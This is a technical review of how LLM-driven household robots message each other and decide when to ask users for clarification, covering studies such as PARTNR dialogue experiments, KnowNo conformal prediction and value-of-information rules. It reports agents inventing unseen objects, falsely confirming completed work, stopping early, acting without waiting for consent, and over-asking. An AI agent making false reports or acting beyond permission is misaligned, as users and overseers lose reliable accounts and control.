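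A third option is to set a message's duration by its length. *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this because counting a short message as a full physical action would overstate the time it takes. In one of the paper's two simulated environments, messages travel at 2,500 characters per second, so a 500-character message takes 0.2 seconds, while grasping an object takes 1.6 seconds. Each step lasts as long as its slowest part, so a message adds no time if the partner is busy with a longer action. But the sender can't start a new physical action in that step, and this lost turn will often matter more than the 0.2 seconds.

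| Study | Price of a message | When the partner can use it | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongre and Hakkani-Tür | One turn, or free | The next time it plans | Free text |
| Liu and colleagues | Free | Before its next action | Free text, or a shared memory |
| Seo and colleagues | One turn | One step later | Free text |
| Cai and colleagues | One turn, plus time by length | One step later | Compact facts and plans in their own method |
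| Zhu and colleagues | The time the model needs to write it | Before the joint work starts | Structured, compared with free text |

A message can be out of date by the time it arrives. If the kitchen robot reports that the doorway is clear and then drives into it, the second robot may plan its route from the old report. A time stamp lets the receiver judge how old the information is. The designer must also decide whether a new message interrupts the receiver's current plan. In the setup by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, an incoming message triggers replanning, so even a message that takes no resources to send can require another model call by its receiver.

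Free text can express anything, such as "there's water on the floor by the fridge", but the receiver's model has to interpret it. Ordinary software can check a structured message before anyone acts on it, though only for the cases its designer foresaw. A shared memory replaces messages with a common record that every agent reads and edits. In Liu and colleagues' version, an agent can reserve a subtask, for instance by writing that it plans to fetch the cup.

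### A household team that did worse with dialogue

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür added a message channel to PARTNR, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for two agents. Their agents are a four-legged robot and a humanoid, which start in different rooms. Each has its own language model and its own record of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. Both can carry objects and open furniture, but only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on. The simulator executes the named skills reliably, so failures should mostly come from planning and coordination.

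The researchers compared silent agents, agents that had to give up a turn to send a message, and agents that could attach a message to every action without giving up a turn. They also tested both message conditions with a prompt that encouraged more dialogue. The results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Identical choices" is the share of steps at which both agents, choosing a new action at the same time, picked the same action with the same target.

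| Condition | Success rate | Goals completed | Identical choices | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Costed | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| Costed, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.2 |
| Free | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.2 |

Dialogue nearly eliminated duplicated choices, yet the teams succeeded less often. The turns lost to messages can't explain this. When messages used up turns, agents sent fewer than four per episode, with a budget of 10,000 simulator steps, and success didn't recover when messages used no turns. Duplicated work did little harm with such a large budget, and it may even have protected the silent teams, because one agent could still finish a subtask when the other failed.

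The size of the loss is uncertain, partly because it isn't clear how many episodes the study used. The paper gives 100 in one place and 80 in another, but the five success rates fit neither. A rate of 0.706, for example, would mean 56.5 successes out of 80. The smallest number that fits all five rates is 51, with 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes. With 51 episodes, each rate has a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points. Treated as independent samples, the silent and free conditions differ by about three standard errors, and the silent and costed conditions by a little under two. All teams attempted the same episodes, which probably makes the comparison more precise than that. The costed and free conditions differ by only six successes, and some of that gap may come from the free condition's prompt, which also presented messaging as a normal part of every reply.

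Two other models showed the same pattern. With costed messages, success rates fell by 36.8 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5.0 for Mistral Large, while identical choices fell by 60.2 and 40.5 points, respectively. Mistral Large's loss of success is four episodes out of 80, which could easily be chance, although the paper reports a statistically significant loss for every model. All three models date from 2024 and were far behind the best available when the study appeared. Nobody has yet shown whether current models lose success in the same setup.

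### Messages about things neither agent had seen

To find out what went wrong, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür listed every object, piece of furniture and room that the messages referred to by simulator identifier. They then checked which agent had seen each one by the time it was mentioned.

| Who had seen it | Costed messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 110 | 95 |
| Only the sender | 59 | 31 |
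| Only the receiver | 5 | 4 |
| Neither agent | 337 | 245 |

About two thirds of the mentions (60% to 69% across conditions) referred to something neither agent had seen. Only 12% of the mentions in costed messages, and 8% in free ones, referred to something only the sender had seen. The true share of unseen things was probably higher, since the count missed plain descriptions such as "the lamp". When a language model also counted these in a sample of 60 messages, 168 of 206 mentions (82%) referred to something neither agent had seen.

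Mentioning something unseen isn't always a mistake. An agent that tells its partner it plans to look for a lamp has to mention the lamp before seeing it. In one successful episode, the robot put a toy pineapple on a kitchen counter and told the humanoid exactly where to place the toy food next to it. Two of the four things the robot mentioned counted as unseen by both agents, but the team completed the whole task. Without messages, it completed a third of the task.

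In other episodes, the agents agreed on something false. One team had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and from there to a chair in the dining room. At the first step, the robot reported that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid had just failed to find the kettle, but it confirmed the report and went on to the lamp. The robot then said it didn't know where the kettle was, but the humanoid insisted that this part was already done. After 34 messages, the team had completed none of the task, while the silent team had completed 83% of it.

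Teams with costed messages also tended to stop too early. One agent declared a stage complete, the other confirmed it, and neither continued. In failed episodes, these teams had completed about 40% of the goals on average, compared with about 17% for silent teams, which fits this pattern of stopping partway.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also measured how much the agents' knowledge overlapped, by dividing the number of things both knew about by the number at least one knew about. With costed messages, the final overlap was 0.67 for things the agents had seen themselves. It fell to 0.51 when the count also included everything they had heard about from each other, but rose to 0.86 when the count left out things neither had seen. Accurate messages therefore increased the overlap.

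The fall to 0.51 comes partly from how overlap is calculated. When an agent mentions something it has never seen, the calculation adds it to the receiver's knowledge but not to the sender's, so overlap falls even if both agents now believe it exists. The kettle episode shows why overlap is not enough, because the agents came to agree on a false report.

With free messages, agents also repeated nearly identical status updates, which told the receiver little. A status update was 19 percentage points less likely to mention something new to the receiver than a random choice from the sender's record would have been. With costed messages, it was about as likely to do so as a random choice.

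Unseen objects and false reports could plausibly explain the lost success, but the study doesn't prove it, because no condition removed such content from the messages and changed nothing else. If the software passed on only mentions of things in the sender's own record, 169 of the 511 mentions in costed messages would remain. Of these, 35% would be new to the receiver, compared with 12% without the filter.

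### Teams that needed to talk

Liu and colleagues found large benefits from messages in a different household simulator. They built 96 tasks and ran each in two versions. In the parallel version, both agents can enter every room. In the sequential version, each agent can enter only some rooms, so they have to hand objects to each other, as the two robots do at the kitchen doorway. The table shows success rates for pairs of agents without messages and with one round of messages before each action.

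| Model | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 71.9% → 83.3% | 17.7% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% → 93.8% | 6.2% → 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3% → 80.2% | 7.3% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.4% → 45.8% | 4.2% → 7.3% |

With 96 tasks, the standard error of each rate is at most about 5 points, so the sequential gains of the first three models are much too large for chance to explain. A handover requires two agents to be in the same place at the same time, one holding the object and the other ready to receive it. The agents could arrange this by sending messages, but rarely managed it without them.

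In the parallel tasks, teams that exchanged messages did not always beat a single agent. Each team shares a budget of 60 steps, so two agents get 30 each. A single Gemma4-31B agent with all 60 steps succeeded 83.3% of the time, as often as a pair that exchanged messages. For this model, messages only made up for what the team lost by splitting the work (though a pair finishes sooner if both act at once). For Qwen3-VL-32B, messages raised the success rate above the 58.3% that a single agent and a silent pair both reached. With messages, its success rate rose to 84.4% with four agents and fell to 74.0% in five-agent teams, in which two agents often grabbed for the same object.

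Whether the agents exchanged messages mattered more than how they did it. Liu and colleagues tried broadcasts to everyone, discussions that could run to several rounds, and reports to a leader who then told each agent what to do. In the sequential tasks, Gemma4-31B scored 82.3%, 81.2% and 85.4% respectively, and GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% with all three. Leaders helped most of the smaller teams but became a bottleneck in larger ones. A shared memory improved success in parallel tasks and used far fewer tokens than broadcasting, but it reduced success in sequential tasks, probably because handovers depend on exact timing.

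The content of the messages also seems to matter. Teams succeeded 12 to 13 percentage points more often in episodes where one agent asked another for a specific action, such as grabbing the second apple. In episodes with broad assignments such as "I'll handle the kitchen", the success rate was 2 points higher in parallel tasks and 11.5 points lower in sequential ones. These correlations may not be causal, since agents may divide up rooms more often when a task is already going badly.

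These agents had much more reliable information to talk about than the PARTNR agents did. They started with descriptions of the target objects and a list of possible locations, and at every step the software showed them which goals they had completed. When Liu and colleagues removed the locations and allowed 80 steps, the success rate of GPT-5-mini pairs fell from 91.7% to 34.4%, and a single agent did almost as well, at 32.3%. They didn't test silent pairs in this condition, so the gains in the table apply only to teams that are given the possible locations.

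False reports occasionally spread here too. In 1.0% to 1.5% of episodes, an agent wrongly announced that the task was complete and the team could stop working, and none of these episodes succeeded.

### The cup as free text and as a commitment

In free text, the kitchen robot might write, "I'll bring the cup to the door. Please take it from there." The second robot's model has to infer which cup and door this means, whether the kitchen robot already has the cup, and where to take it. It may send a question back, and each further message requires another model call. Even if the robots reach an agreement, the software has no precise record of which robot agreed to do what.

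Zhu and colleagues designed a message format in which the sender writes out the work of both agents. Adapted to the kitchen, with simplified names for the skills, the message could be:

```text
SELF pick(object=cup_2) > hand_over(object=cup_2, to=robot_b, at=doorway)
REQ robot_b deliver(object=cup_2, to=user)
```

The first line contains the sender's own steps, and the second contains the steps it asks its partner to take. The sign `>` means "and then". Before either robot moves, ordinary software checks that the robots and skills exist, that both lines refer to the same object, and that neither robot would wait forever for the other. The partner can accept the request, reject it, or make a counter-offer from a fixed set of alternatives chosen by the designer. If the partner can't reach the doorway, for instance, it might propose a handover at the kitchen table, if that is one of the alternatives.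 The sender would then revise its message.

If the two sides match, the message becomes a pair of commitments. Zhu and colleagues write a commitment as C(d, c, p, q), meaning that agent d owes agent c the outcome q once the condition p holds. Let H be the verified handover of the cup and T its arrival with the user. The two commitments are then

C(kitchen robot, second robot, always, H)

C(second robot, kitchen robot, H, T)

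The kitchen robot must hand over the cup unconditionally, but the second robot has no obligation until it holds the cup. If the kitchen robot drops the cup on the way, the second robot doesn't set off for the user with an empty gripper. The record also shows which part of the task failed.

Like a met postcondition, a fulfilled commitment doesn't guarantee that the user gets the right cup. The kitchen robot might have written `cup_1`, the white one. Zhu and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of failure by giving the sender false information about which agent should do a job. In 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them, but never completed the original task. With correct information, they completed it in 87.3% of trials.

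The identifier `cup_2` must also mean the same thing to both robots. The agents in this study worked in Minecraft, where all agents use the same item names. Two real robots build separate records of what they see, so the second robot may have no `cup_2`, or may use that name for a glass in its own room. The software then has to keep a shared list of objects or add something to the message that both robots can check, such as a picture of the cup.

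### Shorter messages for the same result

Zhu and colleagues compared their format with two others, using a 0.8-billion-parameter model trained separately for each format. The JSON messages contained the same information as the short format but spelled out every field name. The last column gives the median time the agents took to agree on the work.

| Format | Tasks completed | Tokens written | Message size | Time to agree |
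|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short structured | 128 of 128 | 79 | 76 bytes | 2.3 s |
| JSON | 128 of 128 | 268 | 303 bytes | 7.1 s |
| Free text | 128 of 128 | 266 | 1,061 bytes | 7.1 s |

All three formats worked every time. JSON messages took as long as free text, so structure alone didn't make the agents faster. The short format saved time because it used fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a larger model that only received examples in its prompt, completed all 768 trials with the short format and 766 with dialogue. The short format cut its average time to reach an agreement from 6.2 to 4.3 seconds.

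A complete request also lets the receiver act without a model call, because a simple program can check the requested steps and carry them out. Commitments that covered several stages raised success on new types of task from 91.3% to 98.1% and reduced the number of decisions by a third. Programs have a similar advantage over single actions, and long commitments probably share their weakness when the world changes unexpectedly. Nothing in these Minecraft worlds did, so the study doesn't show how much extra work it takes to revise a long commitment when, for example, someone moves an object.

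The tasks were well suited to structured messages. Each had two possible versions, and one agent knew something the other needed to choose between them. The agents never had to search for objects that might not be there, and every message arrived. These conditions match the theoretical case for communication much more closely than the PARTNR tasks do.

### Deciding whether to send a message

Seo and colleagues let the agent weigh a message against physical actions. Their system, PCE, has a language model write down the assumptions behind its plan, such as "the cup is in the dishwasher", and arrange them in a tree. Each path through the tree describes a scenario S and ends in an action a, which receives the score

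U(S, a) = L(S) · G(a) − λ · C(a)

L is the estimated likelihood of the scenario, G is how much the action would help if the scenario is true, and C is the cost, based on distance for a movement and on length for a message. λ sets the weight of the cost. The language model estimates L and G itself.

Suppose the blue cup has disappeared from the counter. The robot estimates a 40% chance that the cup is in the dishwasher. Finding it there would have a benefit of 0.9, and looking has a cost of 0.2. With λ = 1, looking scores 0.4 · 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.16. The robot also estimates a 60% chance that the second robot has seen the cup. If it has, asking would have a benefit of 0.7. Asking has a cost of 0.05, so it scores 0.6 · 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.37, and the robot asks. If the second robot has been in the garden all day, the chance that it has seen the cup might be only 10%. Asking then scores 0.02, so the robot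 opens the dishwasher.

In C-WAH, a simulated household benchmark, pairs of agents using PCE with GPT-4o mini needed 42.8 steps per task and sent 1.7 messages. Four earlier systems needed between 46.8 and 64.0 steps and sent between 6 and 10 messages. But a version of PCE that couldn't send messages needed only 45.4 steps, fewer than all four. Most of the advantage therefore came from better planning, and selective messaging saved at most two or three steps. Another version, which tried to resolve everything by message first, needed 46.7 steps, but the paper prints the same number for a different variant, so one of them may be a misprint. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so differences this small are uncertain.

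Sending few messages may be the wrong policy when a task needs more than one agent. Cai and colleagues modified the same benchmark so that some objects need two agents to lift them, which the agents discover only when they try. On these tasks, PCE, which sends few messages, succeeded within the time limit 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for CoELA, which sends many. In a second environment PCE did better, succeeding 45.8% of the time compared with 25.0% for CoELA.

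Cai and colleagues' own method did better than both, with 99.3% in the first environment and 58.3% in the second. Its agents exchange compact facts and plans, and they keep facts strictly separate from guesses. The planner uses a language model's estimates of where undiscovered objects might be, but an object enters the record of facts only after an observation, feedback from an action or a message from the partner. This separation could prevent some of the errors in the PARTNR dialogues, but the researchers didn't test it on its own. All the systems also had the same penalty for message length, so the results don't show whether the penalty helps.

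A designer can also set a minimum confidence for messages, as for completion claims. Suppose a true report about the cup saves the partner 20 seconds, a false one costs it 60, and sending the message costs 1. If p is the probability that the report is true, sending is worthwhile when

20p − 60(1 − p) > 1

so the robot should be more than 76% sure. This helps only if the robot's confidence matches how often it is right. The designer can check this by recording the confidence of past reports and comparing it with the outcomes. A model that is right only half the time when it reports 90% confidence needs a higher threshold, or a camera check before it sends anything.

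### Why the results differ

Messages helped most when a task was almost impossible without them. The sequential tasks required handovers, and in the Minecraft tasks one agent lacked a fact that the other had. PARTNR teams already succeeded 70.6% of the time without messages, so dialogue could raise their success rate less and lower it more.

The senders also differed in how much they knew. Liu and colleagues' agents had a list of locations, and Zhu and colleagues' agents received the decisive fact at the start. The PARTNR agents had to discover most of the house while planning, and they filled the gaps with guesses. A receiver can't tell a guess from an observation if both are worded the same way.

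Independent checks limited the damage from false reports. Zhu and colleagues had the software read the agents' inventories after a handover, and Liu and colleagues gave their agents a current list of completed goals. In the PARTNR episodes that ended too early, only the agent's partner confirmed its report, and neither of them had checked.

The models' age probably explains some of the difference, but not all. Seo and colleagues and Cai and colleagues got good results with GPT-4o mini, which is also from 2024. Their software took over much of the deciding about what to send and what to believe.

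A designer can find several of these problems in the trace. If a message mentions an object that appears in none of the sender's earlier observations, the sender may have invented it. If one agent reports something and a second confirms it with no new image in between, the second agent didn't check. Long runs of nearly identical status messages suggest that agents can send messages too freely or that the prompt encourages them too strongly. Two robots reaching for the same cup probably need a way to reserve it.

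A short structured message is better for the handover at the doorway, and it should identify the object using the kitchen robot's own record. The robots can keep free text for things the format doesn't cover, such as the water on the floor. When the second robot reports "cup received", the software should store this only as a report until that robot's gripper sensor and a camera image confirm it. The kitchen robot should keep its gripper closed until then, because it may drop the cup if it lets go based on the message alone.

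## Setting the rule for when an agent asks its user

When the user says "bring me my cup" and there are two cups, the robot can pick one or ask which one the user means. Asking takes the user's attention and the robot's time, but if the robot guesses, it may bring the wrong cup. The designer has to decide what kinds of message the robot can send its user and set a rule for when it sends them.

### Four kinds of message to a user

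A robot may contact its user for several reasons, and it needs something different back each time.

| Kind of message | In the kitchen | Does the robot wait? | What it needs back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the user's wish | "Is your cup the blue one or the white one?" | Yes | A choice, possibly one the robot did not offer |
| Request for permission | "The cup is in your bag. May I open it?" | Yes | An explicit yes |
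| Request for physical help | "I can't open this cupboard. Could you open it?" | Yes | A change in the kitchen |
| Notice | "I've found your cup and I'm on my way." | No | Nothing |

The robot's confidence should decide only whether it asks what the user wants. If it is 99% sure which cup the user means, it can bring that cup without asking. It still needs permission to open the user's bag, even if it is 99% sure the user wouldn't mind. Listing the actions that need permission and having the software block them until the user agrees is safer than relying on the robot's confidence. If the robot asks the user to open a cupboard and the user says "done", the robot should check that the cupboard is open before reaching in, because the user may be mistaken.

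Thea, the robot software by Wang and colleagues, covers all of these messages with two tools. `query_user` is blocking, meaning that the robot waits for a reply. `notify_user` is non-blocking, so the robot sends the message and carries on. For the cup, the calls could be:

```python
query_user(
    question="Is your cup the blue one or the white one?",
    candidate_refs=["cup_2", "cup_1"],
)
notify_user(
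    message="I've found your cup and I'm on my way.",
    notification_type="progress",
)
```

The candidate references tie the user's answer to an identifier, here `cup_2`, which the robot can pass straight to Thea's grasping tool, `pick_up`.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated both tools on a two-armed robot. When a user wanted a bottle of water and the robot found none, it asked which other drink to bring and then delivered orange juice. In another run, the robot was tidying a workstation while the user was away. It notified the user that it would throw away an empty juice bottle and did so without waiting, so the user had no chance to object. That hardly matters with an empty bottle, which the user can take out of the bin, but a robot should ask permission before doing anything harder to undo.

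Thea runs one tool at a time, so a blocking question stops all other work until the user replies. The designer should set a time limit and decide what happens when nobody answers. For example, the robot could leave both cups where they are and report that it is waiting. A non-blocking question would save time, because the robot could ask it at once and drive to the counter while the user thinks. It would need to stop only where the two answers lead to different actions.

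### Doubts that a camera can settle

A robot may be unsure what the user wants or unsure about the state of the world. It can often check the state of the world by looking, but only the user can tell it what they want, if they haven't already.

Thea's scene record labels objects by type, so it might list three cups without their colours. If the user asks for "the red cup", the model can check the stored images instead of asking. In one demonstration, a user wanted a power bank that was missing from the record. The robot opened and closed the upper drawer of a cabinet, then found the power bank in the lower one. In the case of the missing water, the robot had already looked and found none, but it could not learn which other drink the user would like by looking further.

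The question "which cup?" can express either doubt. It is about the world if the user asked for the red cup, and about what the user wants if they asked for "my cup". A past answer can help the robot work out what the user wants, and Thea saves such answers as standing preferences so that the robot doesn't ask twice. The saved answer should include who gave it and when, since another member of the household may also say "my cup" and mean the white one.

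### Leaving the decision to the model

The simplest rule is an instruction in the prompt. Thea's prompt tells the model to ask when the request and the current evidence are not enough, and leaves that judgment to the model. This approach needs no data and works with any model, but the designer can't set how often the robot asks or how often it guesses wrong.

A prompt can make the judgement more specific. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that a single confidence score can be low because the action is difficult or because the request is unclear, and that only an unclear request calls for a question. In the proposed method, the agent therefore reports two scores at every step, one for its confidence in the action and one for the uncertainty of the request. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request has only one correct reading, 0.5 if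 it leaves open a choice where the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent has to ask if this score is 0.5 or higher.

Matsnev tested this with five models on versions of the household tasks in ALFWorld and the shopping tasks in WebShop. Half the tasks lacked a detail, as in "put a mug somewhere". In the household tasks, agents that reported two numbers made the right decision about whether to ask 68% of the time on average, compared with 58% for agents that reported only a confidence score. The study's main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of unclear tasks in which the agent asked with the share of its questions that were justified. In the household tasks, it rose from 0.39 to 0.68, which is only slightly above the 0.67 an agent would score by asking in every task. In the shopping tasks, agents that reported two numbers averaged 0.46.

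The same prompt also produced very different behaviour in different models. GPT-5.1 asked in 48% of the unclear household tasks, and 94% of the tasks in which it asked were unclear. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked in 93% of the unclear tasks, but 41% of the tasks in which it asked had no missing detail, and its task success fell from 54.0% to 22.9%. Task success for the other four models changed by between −3 and +10 points. After the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked in 4% of the unclear tasks instead of 48%. A designer who changes the model or the threshold should therefore expect to test the prompt again.

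### A threshold taken from past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's scores to select a set of options, and guarantees how often that set contains the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to apply it to robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
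2. The model has to choose a letter, and the software reads off the probability that the model assigns to each one. (The probability of a whole sentence would depend too much on its length.)
3. Before deployment, the designer collects past cases in which a person has marked the right option, and records the score that the model gave that option.
4. The designer sets the threshold at a score that the right option reached often enough. With N past cases and an accepted failure rate ε, it is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉th highest recorded score.
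5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If one option remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks the user to choose among them.

Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases, which took 1.5 hours to label for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps. For a target of 85%, the threshold is the 341st highest score. The table shows how the kitchen robot would act in three situations if this score were 0.15.

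| Option | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bring the blue cup | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| B: bring the white cup | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| C: bring both cups | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| D: bring a glass | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Options that reach 0.15 | A and B | A | A and B |
| What the robot does | Asks "blue or white?" | Brings the blue cup | Asks "blue or white?" |

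A higher target leads to more questions. For a 95% target, the threshold would be the 381st highest score. If that score were 0.09, the white cup would also pass in situation 2, and the robot would ask. If only E passes, or nothing does, the robot has no action to carry out, so the designer should make it ask in those cases too.

The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the 400 past ones. The score of its right option is then equally likely to take any rank among the 401 scores, so the chance that it matches or exceeds the 341st highest past score is at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

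That figure is an average over all the sets of past cases the designer might have collected, and a particular set of 400 may be unusually easy. To be 99% sure of reaching at least 85% with the set actually collected, the designer would have to calibrate for about 89%. Ren and colleagues make a correction of this kind.

For a task with several steps, they record the lowest score among its correct options. If these options scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the task's score is 0.2. The guarantee then covers the whole task, but the threshold is lower and the robot asks more often at each step.

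The method needs the model's probabilities, and Matsnev notes that most commercial interfaces don't provide them. A substitute is to run the model many times with varied prompts and count how often it chooses each option. When Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 runs per decision, in some cases the model never chose the right option, so that option scored zero.

### KnowNo's results and what they depended on

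Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on physical robots with PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. One robot arm sorted toy food according to a user's partly unstated preferences. Another robot handled objects in an office kitchen, where it was given instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there were two bowls and one was metal.

| Task | Target | Success when never asking | Success with KnowNo | How often KnowNo asked |
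|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 38% | 74% | In 92% of trials and 58% of steps |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 51% | 76% | In 67% of trials |

Asking almost doubled success in the sorting task, but the robot interrupted its user in nearly every trial. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, needed even more help and would have had to ask in 86% of the kitchen trials to reach about the same rate of correct plans. These rates come from 2023 models, so they don't show how often a current model would need to ask.

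The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- New cases resemble the past ones. A new household or a new model calls for new calibration cases.
- The right option is available. E covers actions that the model didn't think of, but the user then has to say what to do. The model's text description must also include the relevant objects, so a blue cup that the object detector overlooked is a problem.
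- The user answers honestly and correctly. Wrong answers add to the failures that the designer has accepted.
- The robot can carry out the chosen action. In the office kitchen, its plan was right in 87% of trials, slightly above the target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks.

Even if all of this holds, the 85% is an average over every case, including those in which the robot asks, so the robot may be right less often when it acts without asking. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) applied KnowNo with GPT-4 to 200 written household tasks, some of which involved safety risks. The options that the system kept included what the user wanted in 84.5% of tasks, close to the 85% target. But it asked in 51.3% of the tasks that were already clear, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time.

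Liang and colleagues call these errors over-asking and overstepping. A robot can also ask the wrong question, for example by offering a Coke, a Sprite or an apple to a user who wants a soda.

When the model first explained which options were valid, guided by similar solved examples, over-asking fell to 6.4% and overstepping to 21.6%. When it then chose the options itself, with no conformal threshold, over-asking fell to zero and overstepping to 3.8%, and the options it kept included the right one 96.5% of the time. Dropping the threshold also gives up the guarantee, and a designer would need to test the method on the robot's own tasks to know whether these results carry over.

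Other researchers have adapted the method to ask fewer or clearer questions. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) has robots ask only when the user's possible wishes lead to different actions. A robot unsure whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce" needn't ask before putting a carrot in it, because the carrot belongs there either way. Designers can also set limits on several risks at once, including how often the robot asks. Across the paper's tests, robots needed 5–30% less human help than with the comparison methods.

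*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) gives each robot in a team its own set of options, so the user can see which robot needs help. The software also avoids scoring combinations of actions across the team, which number 1,000 for just three robots with ten actions each.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

KnowNo's threshold treats all mistakes alike, whether the robot brings the wrong cup or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A rule based on the value of information accounts for how serious each mistake would be. The robot asks its user a question when the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the burden of asking.

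Let p be the robot's confidence in its best option, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a question. If the user's answer is always right, the robot should ask when

L(1 − p) > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L

With a cost of 10 for the wrong cup and 2 for a question, the robot should ask when its confidence is below 80%.

This rule gives the opposite result to the conformal threshold in two of the three situations above. In situation 2, the robot is 76% confident, so acting has an expected cost of 2.4 and the robot should ask. In situation 3, it is 82% confident, so acting has an expected cost of 1.8 and the robot should bring the blue cup. The results differ because the conformal rule depends on whether a second option scores high enough, while this rule depends on how likely the best option is to be wrong.

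Whether the robot should ask depends on the cost of a mistake and the reliability of the user's answers. If the user can send the robot back for the other cup, a mistake might have a cost of only 3, and the robot should ask only when its confidence is below 33%. With two possible cups, the better guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the robot should never ask. If the task is to throw a cup away, a mistake might have a cost of 200, and the robot should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. If the user's answers are right only 95% of the time, asking has an expected cost of 2.5 in the original example, and the threshold falls from 80% to 75%.

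This rule gives the best decision on average if the costs are right and the robot's confidence matches how often it is correct, but unlike conformal prediction, it doesn't guarantee a success rate. Matsnev found that agents were overconfident about their actions with every method and benchmark tested. A robot that reports 85% confidence but is right 70% of the time will skip a question worth asking, since its guesses cost 3 on average. The designer should check and correct the confidence scores before using the rule, as with messages between robots.

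Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the rule to open-ended requests, where nobody can list every possible wish in advance. Their method, called REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good the best action would then be. The agent asks a question when the average of these estimates, minus a penalty for the question and the answer, is higher than the estimate for acting at once.

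Many earlier methods choose the questions that most reduce uncertainty. Asking "Do you want tea or coffee?" can reduce a robot's uncertainty about the user's plans, but the answer doesn't help it choose a cup if both drinks go in the same one. In a test on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two uncertainty-based methods answered about as well as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

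The test closest to robotics was ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, it only matched that agent, so the examples probably explain this lead, but it still asked one eleventh as many questions.

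Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct an answer afterwards. With a small Llama model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections), while the other methods asked more. Prompted reasoning models did not make this adjustment either. At higher reasoning settings they asked very few questions, apparently because the extra reasoning went into the answer rather than into whether the request was clear.

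REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop asking too early. Suppose the user wants one of four equally likely cups, a mistake carries a penalty of 10, and each yes-or-no question carries a penalty of 3 and rules out half the cups. Guessing immediately has an expected penalty of 7.5. Asking one question and then guessing has an expected penalty of 3 + 5 = 8, so an agent that looks one step ahead doesn't ask. But two questions identify the cup for a total penalty of 6. The robot can avoid this problem by showing the user all four cups and asking them to pick one.

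### Choosing between asking and looking

If information is worth its cost, the robot still has to decide where to get it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, calculate this from the agent's possible next actions. A language model writes several readings of the user's goal and estimates, for each reading, how likely each action is to be the right next one. The method then uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one action is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely:

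total entropy = disagreement between readings + average entropy within a reading

The total is the entropy of the action probabilities averaged over all readings. Subtracting the average entropy within a reading gives the disagreement between readings.

For "my cup", one reading might lead with certainty to `pick(cup_2)` and the other to `pick(cup_1)`. All 0.69 of the entropy is then disagreement between the readings, so the robot should ask. Suppose instead that the user has said "the blue one", but the cup isn't on the counter, and every reading gives equal chances to opening the dishwasher and opening the cupboard. The readings agree, so the 0.69 is uncertainty about the world, and the robot should look. In the study, the agent asks if disagreement is above 0.25. If it isn't, the agent checks the world when the average entropy within a reading is above 0.20, and otherwise acts.

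Li and colleagues tested the method on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, where checking means looking things up in a database. When they classified 19,022 steps from such tasks, 89.1% concerned information about the world and 10.9% concerned information that the user had to supply. The shares may differ in a kitchen, but an agent that can get information only by asking will bother its user with things that could be looked up.

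| Agent | Shop | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither asks nor checks in a separate step | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| Can only ask | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| Can only check | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| Chooses by prompted judgement | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
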